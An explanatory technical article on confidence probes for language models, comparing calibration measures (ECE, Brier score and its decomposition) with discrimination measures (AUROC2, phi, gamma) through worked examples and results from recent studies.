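# Discrimination and Calibration in Confidence Probes of Language Models

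## How confidence probes work and what is asked of them

A confidence probe is a small classifier that takes in a language model's internal activations and estimates the chance that the model's answer is correct. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so users need some way to tell which answers to check. A program can use the probe's estimate, a number between 0 and 1, to accept high-scoring answers and send the rest to a person or a stronger model.

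Much of the vocabulary comes from psychology, where researchers have long asked people how sure they are and compared the replies with the facts. Psychologists call the wider subject metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, survey research on metacognition in language models and find no agreement on what the word means there. Researchers attach a probe from outside the model, so they can test whether its numbers are any good without deciding whether the model monitors itself.

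A probe's scores can have good calibration, good discrimination, or both. Calibration is how closely the scores match observed success rates. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Building the classifier

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of activations, called the hidden state, at each token position. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) probes a small model whose hidden states each have 2,048 entries. Information flows from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the last token of a question can reflect the whole question.

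Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use close to the simplest version of the procedure. They gave trivia questions to six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and stored the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They then compared the model's answer with a reference and labeled it 1 if right or 0 if wrong. This produces a table with a vector and a label for each question, which can be analyzed with ordinary statistics.

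Most researchers fit a logistic regression. In the notation of Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, the estimated chance that an answer is right is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each of its entries, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the recorded labels come out as probable as possible. The language model's own weights stay as they were. The researcher then computes p for questions that played no part in the fitting and compares it with the grades.

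Fitting a probe takes little compute once the hidden states are saved. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted theirs to 10,000 hidden states in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and 160 labelled questions were enough for robust results. Their probe is simpler than a logistic regression. It takes the average hidden state for questions the model got right, subtracts the average for those it got wrong, and scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. Such a score can rank answers, but it has no fixed scale, so its calibration can't be assessed until it is converted into a probability.

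Researchers usually choose a probe's layer and token position by trying many. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a separate probe for each layer at a range of positions, all fitted on 3,000 trivia questions. Kale took hidden states both before and after the model had produced its answer, and the later ones gave smaller calibration errors at most layers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed models during the long reasoning they write out before answering. They split the reasoning into stretches that each reach a candidate answer and took the hidden state at the end of each stretch. Their search allowed for a small neural network as the probe but in many cases settled on a linear one.

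Restricting a probe to data from before the answer is harder than it sounds. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports that an early version of its software kept recording while the model wrote, so hidden states from the answer leaked into data meant to precede it. Kirin at first cut each text at the line announcing the final answer, but a later check of 1,557 answers to logic puzzles showed that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion above that line. A probe that reads such text may be checking an answer the model has already written.

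The held-out questions need similar care because researchers often sample several answers to one question. If some of those answers land in the training data and others in the test data, the probe can score well by recognising the question. Kirin traced inflated results in earlier work to a leak of this kind and now splits the data by question. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), which also uses the term "confidence probe", splits its mathematics data by problem.

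Weighting the classes when fitting a probe also affects its calibration. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports probes fitted to 1,600 right and 400 wrong answers, with class weights that make each wrong answer count for more. Such weights keep the rarer class from having too little influence on the fit. If they give the 400 wrong answers the same total influence as the 1,600 right ones, the probe is fitted as if half of all answers were wrong, which divides its estimated odds of being right by four. An answer with a true 0.80 chance of being right, or odds of four to one, then gets a score of 0.50. The order of the scores hardly changes, so discrimination is largely preserved, but the scores are too low to be used as probabilities.

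Finally, what a probe estimates depends on the label it is trained to predict. Ghosh and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would differ in meaning. Those probes estimate consistency, which doesn't guarantee correctness because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

### Rival signals

Three other signals can be used instead of probes. Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Token log-probability is the average log-probability the model gave the tokens in its answer. Agreement among sampled answers is how closely the model's answers match when it is asked the same question several times, often after grouping answers that mean the same thing.

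Stated confidence, like agreement, needs no access to the model's internals, so it works even with commercial systems that return only text. But the stated figure can be nearly constant. When Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen models for a figure from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They then let the same models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and two points off for a wrong one. The models passed on 26.8% of those high-confidence questions, which suggests that stated confidence depends heavily on how one asks for it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a possible reason. Linear probes could predict both actual accuracy and stated confidence from the activations, but the two lay along separate directions.

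Log-probability needs no extra computation, since the model already produces it. Cacioli (2026) uses it as the confidence signal in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but concedes that it really measures fluency. Agreement takes the most computation because it requires several answers to each question, and Ghosh and colleagues drew ten. A probe needs labelled data once and then a single weighted sum per answer.

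### Base rates and the two tasks

The base rate is the share of correct answers in a set. It depends on both the model and the questions, and it varies widely. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) list success rates from 14%, for a small Qwen model on programming problems with five attempts allowed, to 92%, for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics with a majority vote over five attempts. Researchers also change the base rate through the questions they select, as Kale did by ensuring that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. This makes the measurements more stable but produces a base rate that would not occur in use.

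A high base rate of correct answers makes any signal that leans towards "right" look better than it is. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the simplest case: if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a judge that calls every answer right is correct 80% of the time without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Psychologists distinguish two tasks so that they can measure skill at answering separately from skill at judging answers. For the question "In which country is the city of Hungerford?", from the data of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the type-1 task is to name the country, and the type-2 task is to judge whether the country just named is the right one. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) start from a table that counts how often high and low confidence occur with right and wrong responses. All the type-2 measures they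 review for sensitivity (their word for discrimination) can be calculated from the joint distribution of confidence and accuracy in this table.

They also separate sensitivity from bias, the overall level of confidence a person expresses. Someone who doubts every answer out of shyness may still have a good sense of which answers were right. In human studies one person does both tasks, but with a confidence probe the language model does the type-1 task and the probe does the type-2 task. A weak type-2 result may therefore mean that the probe is poor or that the hidden state held too little information.

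### Two probes for the same 1,000 answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, a base rate of 0.70. Two probes score the answers.

| Probe | Score | Answers with that score | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| B | 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| B | 0.60 | 400 | 160 | 40% |

Probe A's probabilities match the success rates exactly, while Probe B's are too high by 5 percentage points in one group and 20 in the other. Probe A cannot score right answers higher than wrong ones, since it gives every answer the same score. Probe B usually does, giving the higher score to 540 of the 700 right answers and 60 of the 300 wrong ones.

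Probe A would not help someone with time to check 400 answers decide which ones to check. Probe B picks out a group of 400 that contains 240 of the 300 mistakes. Yet Probe A is better calibrated, and researchers commonly summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. Cacioli makes the same point with a similar pair of imaginary models.

Logistic regression produces Probe A whenever the hidden states carry no usable information about correctness. The weights w go to zero, and the constant b goes to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which makes the probe return the base rate of 0.7 for every answer. Real probes fall somewhere between the two. Subhnil and colleagues found that their probe was calibrated on held-out problems but separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than a classifier that used eleven features of the written text and no hidden states.

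### Where the grades come from

Every number in that table depends on which 700 answers were graded as right. Grading is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder for free-form answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that writes "the FBI" when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which strict string matching marks wrong. Many researchers therefore use a second language model to grade answers, but it also makes mistakes. In a survey of 67 papers on confidence signals for generated text, *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) found that 91% used software to grade answers, and only 23% of those had compared the software with human judgement.

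Grading errors can be large. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A grader with the same error rates would mark only about 408 of the 1,000 answers above as correct, so Probe A, which was perfectly calibrated, would look very overconfident. If the grader missed the same share of correct answers in both of Probe B's groups, their success rates would fall from 90% and 40% to about 52% and 23%, and the gap between them would shrink from 50 percentage points to 29. The grader alone would cause these changes. Probe A had no discrimination to lose, so only Probe B's would appear to fall. Ilia and Aziz found similarly uneven effects in practice. When seven signals were compared using a poor grader, the one that was best by human judgement often ranked fourth to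 sixth.

Even the base rate can depend on how the experiment is set up. Kirin first let a model write at most 224 tokens per grade-school maths problem, and 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the software could parse were correct. Many of the earlier "errors" were solutions cut off by the token limit, so a probe trained on those labels would have learned partly to predict length.

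Grading errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) repeats an argument by Santilli and colleagues that if the grader tends to mark long answers wrong and the confidence signal tends to score them low, the signal gets credit for predicting the grader's mistakes. Cacioli had to withdraw a main result after finding that the grading software was biased against wordy models. Checking a sample by hand is the obvious precaution and doesn't take much work. Ghosh and colleagues had people review 200 grades and found 195 correct. In the other five cases, the software had rejected correct answers to maths problems because of their formatting.

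Grading errors are a greater danger for probes than for the rival signals, because probes are both trained and tested on the grades. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signals to Transfer* that how researchers construct the labels significantly affects how a probe behaves. If a grader wrongly fails long answers, a probe trained on its grades can learn to detect long answers and will then score well when tested against the same grader.

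## Calibration and the probe that knows only the base rate

Probe A, which scores all 1,000 answers 0.70, is perfectly calibrated by the standard measure. Logistic regression produces a probe close to Probe A whenever the hidden states hold little information about correctness, so good calibration is weak evidence that a probe separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Expected calibration error

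To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts answers into bins by score, compares each bin's mean score with the share of its answers that were right, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc(b) the share of those that were right, and conf(b) their mean score. Probe A's scores all fall in one bin, with a mean score of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.70, so its ECE is 0. Probe B's scores fall in two bins. Mean score and accuracy differ by 0.05 in the bin with 600 answers and by 0.20 in the bin with 400, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. Probe B therefore has the worse ECE, although it is the useful probe.

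This flaw is well known. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, warns that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence for every question. Yet researchers often report ECE with only accuracy alongside it. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) lists influential papers that do this, including two early ones on question answering with language models. Accuracy can't reveal that the scores are constant, because it doesn't depend on them.

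ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. In principle, it compares each score with the success rate of all answers that got exactly that score, but real probes rarely give two answers the same score, so researchers group nearby ones. Suppose we changed Probe A's scores to 0.7001 for the right answers and 0.6999 for the wrong ones, which would separate them perfectly. With 15 bins of equal width, all the scores would still share a bin and ECE would stay at practically zero. With 10 bins, 0.70 is a boundary, and ECE would jump to 0.42, because every answer in the upper bin is right and every answer in the lower one is wrong. Both bin counts are common. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses 10 and checks the result with bins that hold equal numbers of answers, which is sensible when scores cluster and leave most equal-width bins empty.

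Small test sets can also make a well-calibrated probe look miscalibrated. If ten answers each have a 0.70 chance of being right, their success rate will differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points on average, just by chance. With 100 answers, the average difference is about 4 points. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel, and finer bins add more noise. An ECE of 0.11, like Probe B's, is a real defect when it comes from two bins of several hundred answers, but it could be chance when it comes from ten bins of ten.

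### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between scores and outcomes:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the score of answer i and y_i is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Probe A's squared error is 0.09 on each right answer and 0.49 on each wrong one, which averages to 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Probe B gets 0.1675, so the Brier score puts the two probes in the opposite order from ECE.

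The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split this score into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ_k (n_k / N)(p_k − a_k)²

resolution = Σ_k (n_k / N)(a_k − a)²

uncertainty = a(1 − a)

The sums run over groups of answers that share a score p_k. The success rate of group k is a_k, and a is the base rate. Reliability is similar to ECE but squares the gap between each group's score and its success rate, so lower is better. Resolution is high when the groups' success rates are far from the base rate, which means that the scores separate answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no probe can change it.

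| Probe | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.0175 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.1675 |
| B, with scores changed to 0.90 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Probe B loses 0.0175 through poor calibration and gains 0.06 through sorting. Replacing each of its two scores with the success rate observed at that score removes the loss without changing the gain.

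The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by giving its true estimate. If an answer has a chance q of being right, a score of p has an expected squared error of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Suppose a probe can separate answers with a 0.90 chance of being right from answers with a 0.40 chance. If it scored them all 0.70 instead of giving those chances, its Brier score would rise from 0.15 to 0.21, but its ECE would be zero either way. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out, so an uninformative classifier can achieve a perfect value.

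*Probability calibration*, in the guide to the software library scikit-learn, notes that a model can have a lower Brier score despite worse calibration if it discriminates better, as Probe B does. Brier scores also can't be compared directly across sets of questions, because they depend on the base rate, a. A probe that always outputs the base rate gets a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when half the answers are right and 0.09 when 90% are, so the useful comparison is how far a probe's score falls below a(1 − a).

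Training against the Brier score doesn't guarantee resolution either. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for right answers minus the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but discrimination did not improve as measured by AUROC2, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one (covered in the next section). Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's stated figures were below 0.5. This kind of training can reinforce only the figures that a model produces during training, so Qwen3-8B mostly shifted its replies among a few high values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its mean stated confidence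 was only 9.7% lower.

### Why a fitted probe matches the base rate

Probes get the average right almost for free, and a short calculation shows why. Fitting a logistic regression means minimizing the log loss

L = −Σ_i [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

with p_i = σ(w·h_i + b). The derivative of L with respect to the constant b is simply Σ_i (p_i − y_i). At the minimum it must be zero, so the scores add up to the number of right answers. The mean score on the training data therefore equals the share of those answers that were right, whatever the hidden states contain. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting, but the result still holds as long as the penalty leaves out b.

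Medical statisticians call this property "mean calibration", meaning that the average predicted risk equals the observed rate. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, put it at the bottom of a hierarchy of calibration standards. If new questions resemble the training questions, the probe's mean score on them will also be close to the base rate. If its scores also barely spread out, that is enough for a low ECE. Sarfati and colleagues compared probes across 36 layers, three designs and seven positions in the text, and summarized the results with the Brier score because "a near-chance probe is trivially low-ECE".

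The same problem affects comparisons between types of probe. Kale fitted several types to 600 training answers per subject and tested them on 400 more, averaging over five models. Logistic regression had the lowest calibration error, and small neural networks did substantially worse in every subject. Kale takes this as a sign that information about confidence is largely linear in the hidden states, but also suggests that the neural networks overfitted, which seems the safer explanation. A probe that ignored the hidden states would also have had a very low calibration error, so a claim about what they contain needs a measure of discrimination.

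Matching the average doesn't guarantee a low ECE. When a hidden state has more entries than there are training answers, the probe can usually fit every training label, with scores close to 0 and 1. The average score then matches the average label on the training data, but scores on new answers stay extreme and are often wrong.

That is probably what happened to the probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026), which predicted whether a proposed answer to a medical exam question was correct. The probes were trained with 800 examples on hidden states of thousands of entries, taken from four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 78% of the time on text in the style they were trained on, but their ECE averaged 0.341 across the four models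 and four writing styles. Each question appeared once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, so the base rate was exactly 50% in training and testing, and a probe that always returned 0.5 would have had an ECE of zero.

### Balanced training data

Mishra and colleagues both trained and tested on balanced data. Balancing usually causes trouble when a probe trains on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and then scores a model with a different base rate. The probe's mean training score is 0.5, so it has learned the wrong average for that model. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces how models acquire knowledge from their training data, fits probes to exactly one right and one wrong answer per question, however often the model gets the question right. The base rate matters little for measuring how much knowledge a model retains, which is the paper's aim, but it would matter a great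 deal to anyone who read the scores as probabilities of being right.

Like the class weights in the previous section, balancing divides the estimated odds that an answer is right by the true ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which is 7/3 for the 1,000 answers above. Probe A would return 0.50 for every answer, with an ECE of 0.20. The corrected version of Probe B would return about 0.79 and 0.22 instead of 0.90 and 0.40, with an ECE of 0.13. Adding ln(7/3), or about 0.85, to the constant b would undo this error in both probes.

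The best evidence on this comes from medicine. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) fitted logistic regressions to data on 3,369 women with tumors in or near an ovary, about 20% of which were malignant. They used the original data and three balanced versions, made by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones, or creating artificial malignant cases with a method called SMOTE. All the models ranked a malignant case above a benign one 79% to 80% of the time. The predicted log-odds of cancer were about right on average without balancing but too high by 1.3 to 1.5 with it, consistent with the 1.44 from the calculation above. A doctor who relied on the balanced models would have sent too many women for surgery.

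Later work found the same on a larger scale. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, describes one project with 1,566 prediction models and another with more than 600,000 patients. Resampling did not generally improve discrimination in either project, and it worsened calibration in both. The review also cites simulations in which recalibration could not always correct the problem. When the aim is to catch more of the rare class, moving the decision threshold works about as well as balancing and does not change the probabilities.

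### Recalibration

Recalibration uses graded answers to learn a function that turns scores into probabilities. There are two standard methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B))

where f is the raw score, and A and B are the two numbers that make the observed outcomes most probable. (A is negative when high scores go with right answers.) Isotonic regression instead looks for the step function that minimizes squared error, with the single restriction that a higher raw score never gets a lower probability. It can fix any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it overfits easily. scikit-learn advises that it does as well as Platt scaling or better once there are more than about 1,000 examples. The guide also recommends fitting either method on data that played no part in fitting the probe, since a probe looks better on its own training data than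 on anything new.

Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can add discrimination. The new score depends only on the old one, so two answers that shared a score will still share one. In Murphy's decomposition, the scores p_k appear only in the reliability term. Resolution depends on the groups' success rates, which change only if recalibration merges groups, and merging can never raise resolution. This is why correcting Probe B's scores left its resolution at 0.06, and why no correction could help Probe A. Platt scaling also keeps the order of the answers, so it leaves AUROC2 unchanged. Isotonic regression can change AUROC2 slightly by creating ties.

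Mishra and colleagues tried both methods on their probes. Platt scaling cut the mean ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic regression cut it only to 0.234, which they attribute to overfitting. They fitted each curve on about 100 examples and tested it on 100. After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style still had an ECE above 0.05, the conventional limit for good calibration. This is only weak evidence of poor calibration, because with 100 test examples spread over several bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would usually exceed 0.05 by chance.

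Recalibration can also destroy discrimination while improving ECE. Chidambaram and Ge demonstrated this with an image classifier, using 10,000 images for recalibration and 40,000 for testing. Temperature scaling, a method with one adjustable number, cut ECE from 0.094 to 0.026. They then replaced every confidence score with the classifier's average accuracy on the 10,000 images, which turns any classifier into Probe A. ECE fell to 0.002, well below what any of the established methods achieved. But the Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275, whereas temperature scaling had improved it slightly to 0.220.

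### Three signals on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in language models. They compared stated confidence, a linear probe and agreement among sampled answers, and fixed their hypotheses and pass rules in advance. They tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of questions: popular facts, obscure facts, deliberately difficult short-answer questions, grade-school maths, and easier and harder competition maths. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, or cells, had 500 questions, with 60% used for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing.

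The probe took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt as input, and agreement was computed from ten sampled answers per question. They asked for stated confidence in three formats, but the highest rank correlation between any two was 0.25, far below the 0.60 they had required. For the comparison, they used a format with five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and gave each label a fixed probability.

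They had predicted that agreement would be best calibrated, then the probe, then stated confidence. On the pooled test questions, ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement. The gap between best and worst was 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.027, so they could not distinguish the signals by ECE, and the prediction failed by the rule they had set.

The pooled figures also covered different questions for each signal, because stated confidence was usable in far fewer cells than the other two. Ghosh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 842 test questions (from 10 cells) that had all three signals. The models answered 28% of these correctly.

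| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but the highest (worst) Brier score, while agreement had the highest ECE and the lowest Brier score. Agreement's resolution was about twice that of stated confidence, which more than offset its poorer calibration in the Brier score. The number of bins again affected the comparison, as the probe looks clearly worse calibrated than stated confidence with 15 bins but practically the same with 10.

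Stated confidence got its low ECE in much the way Probe A does. In 9 of the 10 cells it never rose above 0.50 after recalibration, so it stayed close to a low base rate. It was slightly more informative than Probe A, since a constant score of 0.28 would have had a worse Brier score, 0.202. But some of its advantage over a constant probably comes from differences between the cells. Before recalibration, stated confidence and the probe were almost uncorrelated across the test questions (0.086). After recalibration within each cell, their correlation was 0.83, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells. Recalibration had given both signals the base rate of each cell, and a signal can gain resolution on pooled data just by reflecting which cells are hard.

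The table doesn't show that agreement beats confidence probes in general, because Ghosh and colleagues trained their probes on the consistency of the sampled answers, not on correctness. They labelled a question "inconsistent" if its ten answers varied in meaning more than the median for its cell, so about half the questions in every cell got that label, however often the model was right. A probe trained on correctness might have done better on all five measures.

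It is also unclear how much the probes depended on the model's internal state. Ghosh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the same consistency labels from only the words of the question, weighting each word by how rare it was. They compared it with the probe at each cell's earliest layer where the probe was reliably informative. The probe failed to beat the text classifier in 12 of 24 usable cells, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions. The text classifier can do well because some kinds of question draw varied answers and can be recognized by their wording.

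The probe's best layer beat the text classifier in all 24 cells, but it was chosen from 21 depths on the same questions that produced the result, which favors the probe. A text classifier takes almost no compute to run, and any claim that a probe recovers a model's confidence from its hidden states should include one for comparison. We don't know whether the pattern holds outside the Qwen2.5 family, and the matched comparison covers only a third of the cells.

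### Equal ranking, different probabilities

Sarfati and colleagues report the opposite case, in which two signals have the same discrimination but different calibration. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. Their probe uses a summary of how the entries of the hidden state vary together across the prompt and the model's reasoning, rather than the hidden state at one token position. They trained it on graded forecasts to predict whether each would prove right. The test set had 302 questions with ten forecasts each.

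The probe ranked forecasts no better than the model's stated confidence, with an AUROC2 of 0.756 compared with 0.758. It was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. The model was overconfident at the top of the scale. Forecasts it gave a 0.93 chance were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

They repeated the test on questions from two unfamiliar news sources. On Sky Sports questions, ECE was 0.064 for the probe and 0.089 for stated confidence. On Al Jazeera questions, it was 0.140 and 0.178. The probe was better calibrated on both sources, but its ECE on the Al Jazeera questions was more than three times its ECE on the original test. Stated confidence lost most of its discrimination on the Al Jazeera questions, with an AUROC2 of 0.587.

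The differences were larger for two general-purpose models. For GLM-4.7-Flash, ECE was 0.054 for a probe and 0.287 for stated confidence. For the larger GLM-4.5-Air, it was 0.102 and 0.255. The probes also had higher AUROC2 on both models. But many of the texts used for the probes already contained a draft of the answer or a stated probability, and when Sarfati and colleagues removed those, the probes' advantage in AUROC2 was clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

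The forecasting probe had learned from thousands of graded forecasts what success rate went with each internal state, while the stated confidences were compared without any recalibration. Platt scaling or isotonic regression can make the same kind of correction, such as changing a stated 0.93 to 0.70 and a stated 0.75 to 0.44, without access to hidden states. Since AUROC2 was equal, recalibrating the stated confidences on the same graded forecasts might well have closed most of the gap with the probe.

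Their own maths experiment suggests as much. They trained probes on standard maths problems, tested them on harder competition problems, and this time recalibrated the rival signals with isotonic regression. For a Qwen3-8B trained to improve its stated confidence, the recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still discriminated better, with an AUROC2 of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best rival, the log-probability of the response.

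For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe beat recalibrated log-probabilities on both discrimination (AUROC2 of 0.894 against 0.752) and calibration (ECE of 0.083 against 0.270). The recalibration curve had been fitted to one set of problems and failed on a harder one. Probes can fail in the same way. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual questions kept their ranking ability on a set of maths problems but not their calibration.

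## Discrimination between right and wrong answers

A probe whose probabilities are wrong on a new set of problems may still score right answers above wrong ones. Psychologists measure this ability with signal detection theory, which they developed to study how people tell faint signals from noise.

### Hits and false alarms

Choose a threshold, say 0.80, and treat every answer that scores above it as high-confidence. In the terms that Fleming and Lau use, a right answer above the threshold is a hit and a right answer below it is a miss. A wrong answer above the threshold is a false alarm, and a wrong answer below it is a correct rejection. These are Probe B's counts for the 1,000 answers:

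| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.80 | 540 (hits) | 60 (false alarms) |
| Score below 0.80 | 160 (misses) | 240 (correct rejections) |
| Total | 700 | 300 |

The hit rate is the share of right answers above the threshold, 540/700 or 0.771. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers above it, 60/300 or 0.20. Discrimination depends on these two rates, which come from the columns, while calibration depends on the share of right answers in each row.

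### The type-2 ROC curve

With a stricter threshold, a probe accepts fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold instead of just one.

Probe B has only two scores, so its curve has three points. With a threshold above 0.95, no answer passes and both rates are 0. With one between 0.60 and 0.95, the false-alarm rate is 0.20 and the hit rate is 0.771. Below 0.60, every answer passes and both rates are 1. Straight lines join the points, and the area under them is a triangle plus a trapezoid:

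AUROC2 = ½ × 0.20 × 0.771 + 0.80 × ½ × (0.771 + 1) = 0.077 + 0.709 = 0.786

For Probe A, any threshold passes either all the answers or none. Its curve is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.5. A perfect probe would have an area of 1.

Comparing each right answer with each wrong one gives the same number. The 700 right and 300 wrong answers form 210,000 such pairs. Probe B scores the right answer higher in 129,600 of them, lower in 9,600, and the same in 70,800. Counting each tie as half gives 165,000 out of 210,000, or 0.786. Probe A ties on every pair, which gives 0.5.

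AUROC2 depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged. Recalibrating Probe B cut its ECE to 0, and dividing its original scores by ten would raise its ECE to 0.62, but AUROC2 is 0.786 for all three sets of scores. This makes AUROC2 suitable for scores with no fixed scale, such as those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe. However, a high AUROC2 doesn't show whether the probabilities are well calibrated.

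The base rate doesn't affect AUROC2 either, as long as the score distributions for right and wrong answers each stay the same. Suppose Probe B scores another 1,000 answers, only 350 of them right, and still gives 0.95 to 77.1% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. AUROC2 is still 0.786, but only 270 of the 400 high-scoring answers (67.5%) are now right, and ECE rises from 0.11 to 0.39. In practice, the base rate usually changes because the questions got easier or harder, which is likely to change the distributions too.

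The base rate does affect how precisely a test can measure AUROC2. With 700 right and 300 wrong answers, Probe B's AUROC2 has a standard error of about 0.014. With 950 right and 50 wrong, the standard error would be about 0.029, because there are so few wrong answers to compare with the right ones. With only 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, it would be about 0.044, which is as large as many of the reported differences between methods.

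### Phi and gamma

Psychologists long relied on two correlations instead. Phi is the Pearson correlation between correctness and confidence, both coded as 1 or 0. Gamma, the Goodman–Kruskal coefficient, uses the same pairs as AUROC2 but leaves out ties. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by their sum. Probe B has a phi of 0.53 and a gamma of 0.86.

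Fleming and Lau object that phi and gamma both shift with a person's overall level of confidence. Suppose the evidence behind 700 right answers follows a bell curve centered on 1, and the evidence behind 300 wrong answers follows one centered on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who reports high confidence whenever the evidence exceeds 0.5 gets a phi of 0.36 and a gamma of 0.67. A more cautious person with the same evidence, who reports high confidence only when it exceeds 2, gets a phi of 0.19 and a gamma of 0.78. The second person has a lower phi and a higher gamma, although both people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones equally well.

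AUROC2 is 0.76 for both people if they report the evidence itself. If they report only "high" or "low", it is 0.69 for the first person and 0.57 for the second. So AUROC2 is free of this bias only when the confidence scale is fine enough.

Most probes avoid this problem because they give nearly every answer its own score. Without ties, gamma equals 2 × AUROC2 − 1. With many ties, gamma can be badly misleading. A probe that gave 0.9 to one right answer and 0.6 to the other 999 answers would have a perfect gamma of 1, but an AUROC2 of 0.501. Stated confidence often takes only a few values, so ties matter when researchers compare it with a probe.

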